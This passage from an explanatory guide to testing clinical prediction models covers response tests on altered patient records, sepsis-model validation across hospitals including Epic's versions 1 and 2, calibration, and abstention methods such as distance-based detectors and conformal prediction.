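The model responds as expected in the normal range. When pressure is below 100, its predicted risk correctly rises, but by only 3 points, which is too little to pass. When pressure is above 140, predicted risk falls, which is the wrong direction. The model seems to have learned that higher pressure is always safer, the same error that a one-way rule would force on it.

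The alarm sounds when everything changes together, so a tester who ran only that version would wrongly pass the model. The model adds 25 points at a pressure of 70, but the last column shows that it adds 22 of them even when the pressure is normal. The alarm therefore depends on the other signs, and it could fail to sound for a patient whose heart drug keeps his pulse slow and whose lactate nobody has measured yet.

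One patient is not enough to judge the model, so the hospital repeats the sweep on 200 patients and requires the linked alarm to sound for at least 190 of them. Because of chance, a result of exactly 190 is still compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 91 to 97 per cent.

### A large test of mortality and cancer models

In March 2025, Tanmoy Sarkar Pias, Danfeng Yao and colleagues published a very large-scale response test, *Low Responsiveness of Machine Learning Models to Critical or Deteriorating Health Conditions*. They used four datasets from intensive care and cancer registries to test several machine learning models. Some models predicted death in hospital, and others predicted five-year survival with breast or lung cancer.

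For the mortality models, they generated 177,507 synthetic patients. Some had one vital sign in a critical range and others had several. To create patients who deteriorate over time, they used gradient ascent, a method that changes the inputs step by step in whichever direction most increases a chosen quantity, such as the model's error:

new input = old input + step size × slope of the chosen quantity

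Gradient ascent finds weak points far faster than trying every combination of vital signs. But it uses one model's gradients, so the cases it finds may be harder for that model than for others. The team also drew neural activation maps, in which colour changes show how a network reacts as a patient gets worse, according to Virginia Tech's press release, *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations*.

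| Synthetic patients | Share that the models recognised as high risk |
|---|---|
| One vital sign critical | 22.4 to 37.8%, depending on the model |
| Several vital signs critical | 6.2%, 45.7% and 69.3% for three models |
| Deteriorating over time | 44% |

The cancer models had similar weaknesses. Resampling, which gives a model more examples of the rarer outcome during training, brought little improvement. This is unsurprising, since new examples made from the records of patients who died add little information about conditions that rarely appear in those records.

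The study became known for its finding that the mortality models missed 66 per cent of cases. This figure appears to be an average. The three recognition rates for patients with several critical signs have a mean of 40.4 per cent, and the midpoint of the range for one critical sign is 30.1 per cent. Averaging those two gives about 35 per cent recognised and 65 per cent missed, close to the published figure. Such an average depends on the mix of models and test cases, and it hides the difference between a model that missed 94 per cent of the patients with several critical signs and one that missed 31 per cent.

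News reports gave the 66 per cent figure different meanings. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI models struggle to detect patient deterioration* applied it to cases with critically abnormal vital signs and other indicators of severe decline. Axios' *AI failed to detect critical health conditions* (2025) applied it to injuries that could lead to a patient's death. Virginia Tech made the strongest claim, warning that hospitals relying on today's models would miss 66 per cent of critical injuries. The study cannot support that claim because its cases were synthetic, in proportions the researchers chose, and its models were research benchmarks, not products hospitals had bought.

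The labels are another weakness. Two doctors reviewed only 18 of the mortality cases, about one in 10,000. The researchers inferred the other labels from the normal ranges of vital signs, but many patients with a dangerous reading survive. Even in the highest potassium group of the Mayo Clinic study, about three quarters survived the year. A tester who labelled all of those patients as deaths would mark down a model that correctly gave each one a risk of about 26 per cent, unless the alarm threshold was below that. Some of the synthetic patients may also have been physiologically impossible, particularly those with one abnormal vital sign and the rest normal.

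Distribution shift could also explain the models' failures, since the synthetic patients were far more extreme than most of those in the training records. But an alarm still needs to recognize such patients, because real patients do reach those extremes. Yao said in Virginia Tech's release that predictions are valuable only "if they can accurately recognize critical patient conditions." Distribution shift is a stronger defence when the synthetic patients are impossible, but doctors reviewed so few cases that it is hard to know how many were.

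The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight. The study is more convincing as evidence that a model can pass the usual tests and still barely react to extreme vital signs. Yao prefers to fix this by building medical knowledge into the models.

### Ignoring noise and reacting to change

Engineers often test models for robustness, the ability to give a steady answer when the inputs contain small errors. Responsiveness is the ability to change the answer when the patient really changes. The 1 per cent check that Viceconti and colleagues used tests robustness, so a model that gave every patient the same risk would pass it.

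The two aims can conflict. One way to make a model robust is to limit how steeply its output can change:

change in risk ≤ *L* × change in blood pressure

Suppose repeated cuff readings of the same patient differ by up to 5 mmHg, and the developers don't want that noise to change the risk by more than 1 percentage point. They set *L* to 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2 points per mmHg. When the blood pressure of the man in the sweep falls from 120 to 70 mmHg, his risk can rise by at most 0.2 × 50 = 10 points, from 6 to 16 per cent. The limit that reduces the effect of noise also prevents this fall alone from setting off the alarm at 20 per cent.

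Developers can reduce the noise before it reaches the model. If the errors in successive readings are independent, averaging four readings halves the typical error. *L* can then rise to 0.4, and the same fall in pressure can add as many as 20 points, enough for an alarm. Averaging also delays the model's response, because the average still includes older, healthier readings for a while after the pressure drops.

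Another option is to allow a steep response only where it matters. A change from 125 to 120 should hardly affect the risk, while a change from 85 to 80 should affect it more. A single limit on steepness for the whole range cannot allow for both. A validation report should therefore include results for small changes that should barely affect the model's output, as well as for large changes that should affect it.

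### Vital signs in written notes

Language models read free text, so a tester has to edit sentences as well as numbers. In *DeVisE*, Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) adapted the response test to notes on 1,001 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. They changed one item at a time, such as age, heart rate or systolic pressure, and produced 166,731 altered notes. Eight language models then estimated each patient's risk of death and length of stay.

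The researchers divided each vital sign into bands and gave each band a severity score. For systolic pressure, 90 to 119 scores 0, 71 to 89 scores −1 and 70 or below scores −2, while 120 to 139 scores +1 and 140 or above scores +2. The expected direction comes from the size of the score, ignoring its sign:

change in severity = |new score| − |old score|

A change from 105 to 65 gives 2 − 0 = 2, so the predicted risk should rise. A change from 65 to 85 gives 1 − 2 = −1, so the predicted risk should fall.

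The models received each note in two forms, the full text and a short template with only the patient's demographic details and vital signs. The table shows results for predicting death. "Prediction changed" is the share of alterations that switched the model's answer between death and survival.

| Model | Accuracy, full notes | Right direction, full notes | Prediction changed, full notes | Right direction, templates | Prediction changed, templates |
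|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi4-14B | 28% | 73.1% | 0.9% | 90.1% | 32.4% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 71% | 69.5% | 15.0% | 88.3% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88% | 64.6% | 4.1% | 82.4% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 62% | 62.9% | 7.1% | 88.3% | 33.3% |
| Average of all eight | 62% | 67.1% | 4.4% | 87.9% | 21.9% |

Accuracy was a poor guide to how well a model responded to altered patients. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model on full notes, but the predictions of Phi4-14B, the least accurate, moved in the right direction more often. High accuracy was also easy to achieve because only 7 per cent of the patients died. A program that predicted survival for everyone would be right 93 per cent of the time, yet its prediction would never change when a patient was altered.

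A test also needs to require a minimum change in the model's probabilities, because a test that checks only direction would pass a model that barely responds. On full notes, Phi4-14B met the researchers' standard for a steadily rising response in every comparison, yet its probabilities hardly moved.

All eight models got the direction right more often on the templates. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that the rest of a full note dilutes the effect of the vital signs. Some dilution is reasonable, since a doctor who knows the whole history also gives less weight to one reading. Contradictions may also contribute. If a tester changes the blood pressure to 65 but the next sentence still describes the patient as stable, that description is evidence against the new number.

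The test set has some of the faults of a one-input sweep. Values came evenly from each band, and the lowest band for systolic pressure runs from 1 to 70, so more than half of its values should fall below 40. The scoring also treats very high and very low readings as equally severe, which the researchers acknowledge may not match their clinical effects. A systolic pressure of 145 in intensive care is usually far less alarming than one of 65, so a model whose output doesn't change when pressure rises to 145 may lose marks even though its response is appropriate.

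### Changes that should not matter

A language model can change its answer because of the wording, even when the facts stay the same. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 written cases from a set of medical exam questions, and the model, DeepSeek-R1, changed its answer in 14.9 per cent of them. When they only paraphrased a sentence, it changed its answer in 14.1 per cent. The difference, about seven cases, was not statistically significant. A tester who had tried only the gender swap could easily have mistaken the changed answers for evidence of gender bias.

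Every edit to a text changes the words as well as the fact. Yang, Levy and colleagues therefore recommend a control version of each case, in which a paraphrase alters about as many words as the real edit but keeps the meaning. The tester then compares the two:

net response = change after the real edit − change after the paraphrase

Suppose a model assigns a 70 per cent probability to admitting a patient. Adding a dangerous potassium result raises the probability to 95 per cent, while only paraphrasing the original case raises it to 74 per cent. The net response is the first increase minus the second, or 25 − 4 = 21 percentage points. The researchers make the same comparison with more elaborate measures of the distance between sets of probabilities.

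They advise against relying only on how often the answer flips, because the flip rate misses changes such as a drop in the probability of "yes" from 95 to 85 per cent. Where an edit can go in two opposite directions, such as raising or lowering a value, they recommend a regression that estimates both the direction and the size of the effect. A response test for a dose needs something similar.

When Yang, Levy and colleagues used this control to reanalyse a study that had found medical language models sensitive to gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. With a 5 per cent false-positive rate per test, about six would be expected by chance. The method can still detect real effects, since it found a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies. But a small net response does not make the model safe, because a tool that changes its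 medical answer in one case out of seven after a harmless paraphrase is unreliable for everyone.

Physicians can provide another kind of control. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compares models with physicians on rewritten cases. They decide whether a patient can manage at home, should see a clinician, or needs a test or referral. A rewrite might accidentally change the medical facts, so one analysis kept only the cases in which the majority of physicians gave the same recommendation before and after the rewrite. The physicians' accuracy changed by 0.8 percentage points on average. DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 12.5 points on decisions about visits and 19.5 on decisions about tests and other resources, while Qwen2.5-32B lost 16.3 and 15.6, respectively. Both are fairly small models from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures may not apply to newer ones.

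*Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) uses finer edits. Some of its tests reorder, repeat or paraphrase the evidence, or add irrelevant text, none of which should change the diagnosis. Another test adds evidence of varying strength for a wrong diagnosis, then evidence that corrects it. A good doctor might waver after the misleading evidence but should recover. The paper's method for weighing evidence reduced unwarranted changes of answer, and it also reduced errors after misleading evidence in all five models tested, which suggests that developers can improve both kinds of stability together.

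### Changes that should matter

A model that never changed its diagnosis would pass every test of harmless edits. Testers therefore also need cases in which a small edit makes a different answer correct. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases, each pair made up of a control and a "trap." The trap replaces the few findings that separate the original disease from a close competitor, so that the competitor becomes the right diagnosis, and leaves the rest of the case unchanged.

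Their main measure, the bias trap rate, counts only pairs in which the model diagnosed the control correctly:

bias trap rate = traps given the old diagnosis ÷ controls diagnosed correctly

If a model solves 80 of 100 controls and repeats the old diagnosis in 24 of the 80 matching traps, its rate is 24 ÷ 80, or 30 per cent. Leaving out the other 20 pairs avoids counting ignorance of the disease as a failure to respond.

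Chen and colleagues tested 17 models and found that leading ones had high accuracy on the controls but also high trap rates. They also examined the errors of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. In more than 35 per cent of its errors, it ignored the decisive finding. Where it did mention the finding, 43 per cent of the errors involved too little analysis and 22 per cent involved arguing the finding away to keep the first diagnosis. A doctor reading this last kind of answer would see the right evidence, which could make the wrong conclusion more persuasive.

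Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs, or 27.9 per cent, against seven yes-or-no questions, including whether both cases were plausible and whether the edit was minimal. They accepted 96.1 per cent. This is a much stronger check than checking 18 cases out of 177,507, and it shows that clinical review of a large test set is feasible. One weakness is that GPT-5 was also on the panel of three language models that decided which pairs to include. At least two of the three had to accept the trap's new diagnosis, so the set may leave out some valid cases that such models find hardest.

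In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), the model receives its own earlier answer and a different target answer, and has to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would justify the target. In one success, the question was about the first dose of heparin, a drug that prevents clotting, and the model changed the patient's weight from 50 to 100 kilograms. If the dose is 80 units per kilogram, the correct answer changes from 4,000 to 8,000 units. In one failure, the model changed a male patient to a 24-year-old woman, but its answer stayed the same. The method can expose a model that cannot identify which facts its own advice depends on. However, the same model writes and answers the altered case, and an automated judge rates plausibility, so a model that was consistently wrong about heparin could still pass.

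### Evidence that conflicts

Sometimes it is unclear how the advice should change. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) tests models on medical questions in which both the treatment and the supplied evidence are counterfactual. When given evidence, the models gave largely the same answers as they had for the original treatment. Leading commercial models behaved much like smaller open ones. Models designed for step-by-step reasoning were no more sensitive, and neither was a model trained further on medical text.

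Whether a model is wrong to follow implausible evidence depends on its instructions. A tool that summarises research should report the evidence it is given, but one that advises patients should warn them if that evidence supports an implausible or dangerous treatment. Testers have to decide which behaviour the tool's intended use requires before they can mark an answer wrong.

Real patients can also present conflicting evidence, and testing models on their records avoids impossible cases. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, searched a Boston hospital's records for hours in which intensive-care patients looked well but had low blood pressure. The patients reported no pain and were neither agitated nor deeply sedated, yet their mean pressure had been below 65 mmHg for more than five minutes of the previous hour. The models had to predict whether the patient's organ function would worsen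 substantially within 12 hours.

Language models that answered in a single step leaned heavily towards one answer, either predicting deterioration for most patients or missing most of it. This was easy to see because the researchers had balanced the test set so that half of the 1,000 cases got worse. Among the 25,090 eligible patient-hours, only 8.7 per cent were followed by worsening. On an ordinary ward, a model that nearly always predicted no change would therefore look accurate while missing the patients the hospital bought it to detect.

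Because these patients were real, the labels came from what happened to them rather than from a table of normal ranges. But nobody can see how the same patient would have fared with a normal blood pressure. A tester can combine the two approaches by starting with a real patient who has conflicting signs, raising only the blood pressure to normal, and checking that the predicted risk falls.

<!-- Editor's note, not for print: the researcher marked S9 (the Pias et al. article) "check before use" because a tool refused the journal's page for the same article as not to be used or sought elsewhere. Nothing here shows that anyone cleared it, so I did not draw on S9. The Pias passage rests on the figures in your brief and on S8, S11 and S12. It therefore does not name the model types or give the authors' own reply on distribution shift (Yao's quotation from the press release stands in), and the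 derivation of the 66% is my arithmetic from your figures. If you clear S9, these can be added. -->

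## Validate on other hospitals and flag unfamiliar patients

A response test shows how a model handles altered patient records. Developers also have to measure how often the model is right about real patients. The result depends heavily on how they divide the records, which patients they leave out and where they run the test.

### Keep patients and periods apart

Developers fit a model to one set of records and test it on another. If they divide the records at random, one person's admissions can end up in both sets. For example, if a woman with kidney failure has four admissions in the training set and two in the test set, the model can learn her unusual blood results together with what happened to her, then score well by recognising her. All of one patient's records therefore belong in the same set. The developers of CheXNet, a well-known model for chest X-rays, first split their data by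 image and had to redo the split by patient.

The test records should also be later than the training records, for example from 2024 after training on 2021 to 2023. A random split across all four years trains the model on some patients from the same period as the test patients, but a hospital only ever uses a model on patients who come after those it was trained on.

Developers then have to remove leakage by keeping only the data that was in the record at the time of each prediction. A database may file a lactate result under 8:00, when the nurse took the blood, even though the laboratory didn't report it until 9:30. A model that uses the result for a prediction at 8:15 will do better in the test than it can on the ward.

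Leakage can also come from how developers assemble their cases. If they end septic patients' records when sepsis begins but keep everyone else's until discharge, the non-septic patients' records will contain far more of the events that precede going home, such as coming off a ventilator. The model can then learn to rule out sepsis from signs of approaching discharge.

### Cleaning that removes the hard cases

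Some data cleaning is clearly right. MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records, includes a heart rate of 9,999,999 beats per minute. In *Beyond the Model*, Subedar, Campbell and colleagues (2026) removed heart rates outside the range 1 to 600. This deleted about 500 of 1.16 million entries and lowered the average from 98.6 to 90, while the median stayed at 86.

Other filters exclude patients entirely. One in the study dropped any patient with at least 10 per cent of the first day's hourly vital signs missing or zero. Such gaps are not random, because staff may have disconnected the monitors to take the patient for a scan or an operation.

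Excluding patients with incomplete records can make a model look more accurate than it is. Suppose a model is right about 90 per cent of 800 patients with complete records and 60 per cent of 200 patients with gaps. Its overall accuracy is (720 + 120) ÷ 1,000, or 84 per cent. If the developers drop the patients with gaps, its measured accuracy rises to 90 per cent, although the model is the same.

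Subedar and colleagues report that their 10 per cent filter moved the average vital signs of survivors and non-survivors further apart and made deaths easier to predict, but elsewhere in the paper they say such filters made predictions of death worse. Their study is therefore better evidence that filtering changes the task than that it makes the task easier. They also found that the same filter could improve predictions of death but worsen predictions of a long stay, or the reverse. A validation report should therefore state how many patients each filter removed and give results with and without those patients.

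### Check calibration, then each subgroup

Suppose a sepsis score moves from a hospital where 10 per cent of patients develop sepsis to one where 5 per cent do. If nothing else differs, it will rank patients as well as before, but its risks will be too high. Developers can correct them using odds, which are the risk divided by 1 minus the risk:

new odds = old odds × (odds of sepsis at new hospital ÷ odds of sepsis at old hospital)

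A patient with a predicted risk of 30 per cent has odds of 0.3 ÷ 0.7 = 0.43. The overall odds of sepsis are 0.053 at the new hospital and 0.111 at the old one, so her corrected odds are 0.43 × 0.053 ÷ 0.111 = 0.20, a risk of about 17 per cent. The correction assumes that septic patients have similar records at both hospitals, and that patients without sepsis do too, so it will not help if the new hospital measures lactate later or records it in different units.

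An overall AUROC can be high because the test includes many easy patients. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version of a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records. The model had an AUROC of 0.89 across 198,494 visits to nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. But in 68 per cent of those visits the emergency department sent the patient home, and only 0.3 per cent of the patients sent home had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, 10 per cent had sepsis and the AUROC was 0.75. A doctor on a ward should judge the model by its AUROC for admitted patients.

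The AUROC varied less by sex and race, from 0.88 to 0.92. Estimates for small groups are less certain. Only 36 patients in the "multiracial or other" group had sepsis, so the group's AUROC, estimated at 0.90, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.94.

The same study shows why calibration needs to be checked separately. When the model's score was read as a probability, it differed from the observed frequency of sepsis by an average of 5 percentage points, which is more than the 2.9 per cent of all visits that involved sepsis. Dutta and colleagues caution that a score of 60 does not mean a 60 per cent risk.

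### The Epic sepsis model at Michigan

The first version of Epic's model shows the risk of adopting a tool before testing it on a hospital's own patients. Epic built it from records of 405,000 patient encounters at three health care organisations and released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, updated several times an hour. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.83 (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023, *All models are local*).

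University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, which had not supplied any of Epic's training data (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The AUROC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. The other figures follow by subtraction, and multiplying each count by 10,000 ÷ 38,455 gives the rate per 10,000 admissions.

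| Result | Stays in the study | Per 10,000 admissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, caught | 2,552 − 1,709 = 843 | 219 |
| Sepsis, missed | 1,709 | 444 |
| No sepsis, flagged | 6,971 − 843 = 6,128 | 1,594 |
| No sepsis, not flagged | 29,775 | 7,743 |

Staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The model caught 843 patients with sepsis, but clinicians were already giving most of them antibiotics promptly. The other 183, or 48 per 10,000 admissions, had not received antibiotics promptly. Staff would therefore have had to check 38 flagged patients for each one whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

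According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it would reduce false alarms. But a higher threshold would also make the model miss more cases, and it cannot improve the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

Different definitions of sepsis explain part of the gap between the two sets of results. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the study team said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes alone. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria, which also show when sepsis began. A hospital that wants to treat sepsis earlier needs a reliable time of onset.

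### Predictions made after staff had noticed

A sepsis alarm is of little use after a doctor has started treatment. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested the same version of the model on 77,582 Michigan hospital stays and varied which predictions they counted. They treated the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that staff already suspected sepsis.

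| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before the first such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The middle row is the usual test, which uses only data from before the onset of sepsis. But in 85 per cent of septic stays, staff had placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria, so many of the successes in that row came after someone had noticed the illness. In the last row, 5 per cent of alarms were correct, but 4.9 per cent of all stays involved sepsis, so an alarm carried almost no information.

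The last row may slightly understate the model's performance. Stopping at the first order leaves the model with less data on septic patients. Kamran and colleagues also used each patient's highest score. Patients who never had such an order kept collecting scores until they went home, so they had more chances of a high one. Not every lactate test means a doctor suspects sepsis. Even so, a hospital buying an early-warning model should ask for this third figure as well as the second.

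### Newer versions

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It uses a different type of model, an ensemble of decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) examined version 2's live predictions for 227,091 visits at four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1 at the same sites. When they counted only predictions made before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, version 2's AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

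False alarms remained common. With the threshold set at each site to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. These figures count a patient as caught if any score before sepsis begins crosses the threshold. The researchers also judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within four hours. By that measure, staff would have had to evaluate 24 to 69 alarms to find one case.

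The threshold that caught 60 per cent of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more patients. All four systems had also retrained the model on local records, so the results do not show how well it would work without local retraining.

Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from the first hour when no blood count was available, so they excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 9.8 to 30.1 per cent of septic visits, depending on the site. At Michigan, which had the highest share, counting them as missed would reduce the sensitivity from 60 to about 42 per cent (0.6 × 0.699). An alarm could not have warned staff about these patients much earlier, but a hospital needs the lower figure to estimate what share of its sepsis cases the tool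 will catch.

Dutta and colleagues found that results for version 2 also depend on how researchers define sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 with the definition used for US hospital quality reports, 0.89 with the one Epic uses for training and 0.85 with a public health surveillance definition. Counting only predictions made before the first lactate order lowered the 0.89 to 0.75. A buyer who compares two products' AUROCs without checking the definitions could easily choose the worse product.

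Many hospitals still used version 1 long after these problems came to light. In August 2025, Epic told Wong and colleagues that more than 100 organisations had version 1, while 95 used version 2 for live predictions. The problem may extend beyond sepsis. A review of 22 outside tests of Epic's decision-support tools, covering 2.3 million patients, found no tool with an average AUROC above 0.79, according to TechTarget.

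### Does a model have to work everywhere?

Researchers disagree about what a hospital should conclude when a model fails at another hospital. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 framework for clinicians, calls external validation the minimum for clinical credibility, because tests on data from the original source almost always overstate how well a model will work in practice. A model that works at several hospitals with different routines is also less likely to depend on any one hospital's routines.

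Critics of this view still want models to be tested. Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020), in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, imagine a large hospital that builds a model to predict a contagious bowel infection. The model helps to prevent outbreaks there but fails at a rural hospital, because only the first has a programme to control the use of antibiotics. They argue that the first hospital has no reason to stop using the model, and that forcing one model to fit both places could make it mediocre in each. But the first hospital does need evidence that the model works on its own future patients, and a warning to update it if the antibiotic programme ends.

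Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, argues that whether a model should work everywhere depends on what it predicts. In Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don't Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022), he says that a model based only on biology, such as a standard equation for ten-year cardiovascular risk, should work for everyone. A model that predicts readmission to hospital depends on how each hospital runs, and he would be suspicious if it worked equally well in Palo Alto and Mumbai. He puts sepsis and mortality models in this second group. Sepsis is a biological process, but its records depend on when staff order tests and how they write down the results.

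In *All models are local*, Shah and his co-authors propose replacing external validation with recurring local validation, in which each hospital tests a model on its own records before using it and repeats the test periodically. They argue that a model's passing at one or two outside hospitals is weak evidence that it will work at a third, and that researchers often choose outside datasets because they are easy to obtain. Youssef and colleagues suggest that external validation may not be necessary for models that rely on how care is delivered.

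The Epic results support them on the main point, since the same product needed different thresholds and performed differently at each site. Version 1 also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A hospital could not have used results from elsewhere to predict how many false alarms it would get.

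But local tests have two weaknesses that outside tests can partly make up for. First, they may include too few cases to measure accuracy precisely. If a small hospital has 60 sepsis cases a year and the model catches 36 of them, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 48 to 72 per cent. Second, a model can pass a local test by relying on local habits, such as which patients get a lactate test, and it will keep passing until those habits change. A failure at another hospital can expose that dependence early, and so can a response test. A hospital should therefore require a local test before using the model, and treat results from elsewhere as evidence about why the model works.

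### What happened to deployed tools in new places

Chen, Li and Lin (2026), in *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, looked for this pattern across medicine. They searched for studies published up to January 2024 on AI tools that regulators had approved or hospitals were using. Of the 510 studies, only 171 gave enough detail about patients and accuracy to analyse. Most of the tools worked on scans and other diagnostic tests.

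| Where researchers tested the tool | AI accuracy | Clinicians' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All settings | 81.7% | 77.8% |
| Same country or city as its development | 82.9% | 77.3% |
| A different country or city | 74.1% | 76.3% |

The AI tools outperformed clinicians by 5.6 percentage points in familiar settings. In new settings they trailed clinicians by 2.2 points, but this gap was not statistically significant. Chen and colleagues see a similar pattern in patients whom the research rarely includes, such as those in poorer countries, and suggest that a tool that only matches clinicians could still be valuable where specialists are scarce.

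AI and clinicians may differ in accuracy even when the measured difference is not statistically significant. In lower-middle-income countries, the tools were right 76.7 per cent of the time and clinicians 82.2 per cent. This 5.5-point gap was not significant, which is unsurprising because those countries supplied only about eight of the 164 groups of patients with a known location. No study came from a low-income country.

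The table also compares different tools in different studies rather than following the same tool from one place to another, so the tools tested in new places may have been weaker or had harder tasks. Accuracy depends on how common a disease is. The studies span more than two decades, and few of them involved language models. The review is a reason to demand local tests, but it can't be used to predict how far a particular product's accuracy will fall.

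### Measure how unfamiliar a patient is

Even a model that passes a local test cannot assess every patient reliably. *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* points out that software that must give an answer for every scan will also give one for a lesion unlike any in its training data, and that this answer may be wrong. If the software can abstain, it displays "no prediction, assess as usual" instead.

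One way to decide when to abstain is to measure how far a patient lies from the training data. Suppose an invented model uses systolic and diastolic blood pressure. In its training data, systolic pressure has a mean of 120 and a standard deviation (a typical distance from the mean) of 20. Diastolic pressure has a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10. The two usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. The detector works in four steps:

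1. Express each reading as a number of standard deviations from its mean. A pressure of 150/85 gives *a* = 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5 and *b* = 15 ÷ 10 = 1.5.
2. Combine the two in a way that allows for their correlation: distance² = (*a*² − 2 × 0.8 × *a* × *b* + *b*²) ÷ (1 − 0.8²).
3. Calculate this distance for familiar patients whom the developers kept out of training, and find the limit that 99 per cent of them fall below. Suppose it is 3.0.
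4. Withhold the prediction for any new patient beyond the limit.

| Blood pressure | *a* | *b* | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150/85 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | Predict |
| 150/55 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 4.7 | Withhold |
| 60/30 | −3 | −4 | 4.0 | Withhold |

The first two patients are equally far from the mean on each reading, and checking each reading's range separately would accept both. The detector flags the second because high systolic pressure rarely occurs with low diastolic pressure, though it can, for example when a heart valve leaks.

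The third patient is in shock, and the model withholds its prediction just when he most needs attention. Withholding a prediction therefore has to prompt someone to check on him. If it only leaves a blank on the screen, the detector could make the tool more dangerous.

A detector of this kind also misses anything outside its inputs. For example, a patient on steroids can have ordinary blood pressure and still respond unlike anyone in the training data. With hundreds of inputs, an unusual value in the one that matters can go undetected because the others are normal. The limit in this example also withholds predictions, by design, for about 1 per cent of familiar patients.

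### Conformal prediction

A patient can also be quite ordinary and still hard to judge. Conformal prediction handles this by giving a set of possible outcomes instead of a single one. The user chooses how often the set should contain the true outcome, and past cases determine how large it has to be. For a sepsis model and a target of 80 per cent, it works like this:

1. Take patients with known outcomes whom the developers did not use for training. This example has nine, though real ones need hundreds.
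2. Score the model's error on each as 1 minus the probability it gave to what really happened. A septic patient with a predicted risk of 70 per cent scores 0.30.
3. Put the scores in order: 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.60, 0.80.
4. Add 1 to the number of patients and multiply by the target: (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8. The eighth score, 0.60, becomes the limit.
5. For a new patient, keep every outcome whose score would be 0.60 or less, which means a probability of at least 40 per cent.

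| Predicted risk of sepsis | Outcomes kept | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | Sepsis | Sounds the alarm |
| 55% | Sepsis, no sepsis | Withholds its answer |
| 10% | No sepsis | Stays silent |

The method works for any model. If the new patient comes from the same population as the nine, her score is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten scores. It therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case her set contains the true outcome. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, because the sets for most patients then include both outcomes.

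The guarantee covers all patients, including those for whom the tool withholds its answer by keeping both outcomes. These patients always count as correct, so if they make up 50 of 100 patients, the tool could be wrong about 20 of the other 50 and still reach 80 per cent. The guarantee is also an average over common and rare outcomes, so where sepsis is rare, a tool could meet it by always answering "no sepsis". Developers can fix the problem with rare outcomes by setting separate limits for patients with and without sepsis, if they have enough septic patients.

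The guarantee no longer holds under distribution shift. Suppose the tool moves to a hospital where the model makes larger errors, and 35 per cent of patients have scores above 0.60. The prediction sets now contain the true outcome for only 65 per cent of patients, but the stated coverage is still 80 per cent. Nothing on the screen shows the shortfall, so staff can discover it only by collecting outcomes.

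Repeating the first four steps with local patients fixes this. If the new limit is 0.75, the tool keeps every outcome with a probability of at least 25 per cent, so it withholds its answer for anyone with a risk between 25 and 75 per cent. The tool then meets its target again but abstains much more often. In the meantime, a distance-based detector can catch some of the unfamiliar patients, but only if the difference shows in their inputs.

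### COMPOSER

COMPOSER is a deep learning model for sepsis that withholds predictions when its uncertainty is too high. Wong and colleagues write that the reported accuracy of such newer models has generally been better than that of version 2 of Epic's sepsis model. But accuracy needs to be reported more strictly for a model that can abstain. Suppose 100 patients have sepsis, and the model makes no prediction for 30 of them and correctly flags 56 of the other 70. Its sensitivity is 80 per cent among the patients with a prediction and 56 per cent among all 100. A hospital needs both figures, along with what happened to the 30 patients who had no prediction.

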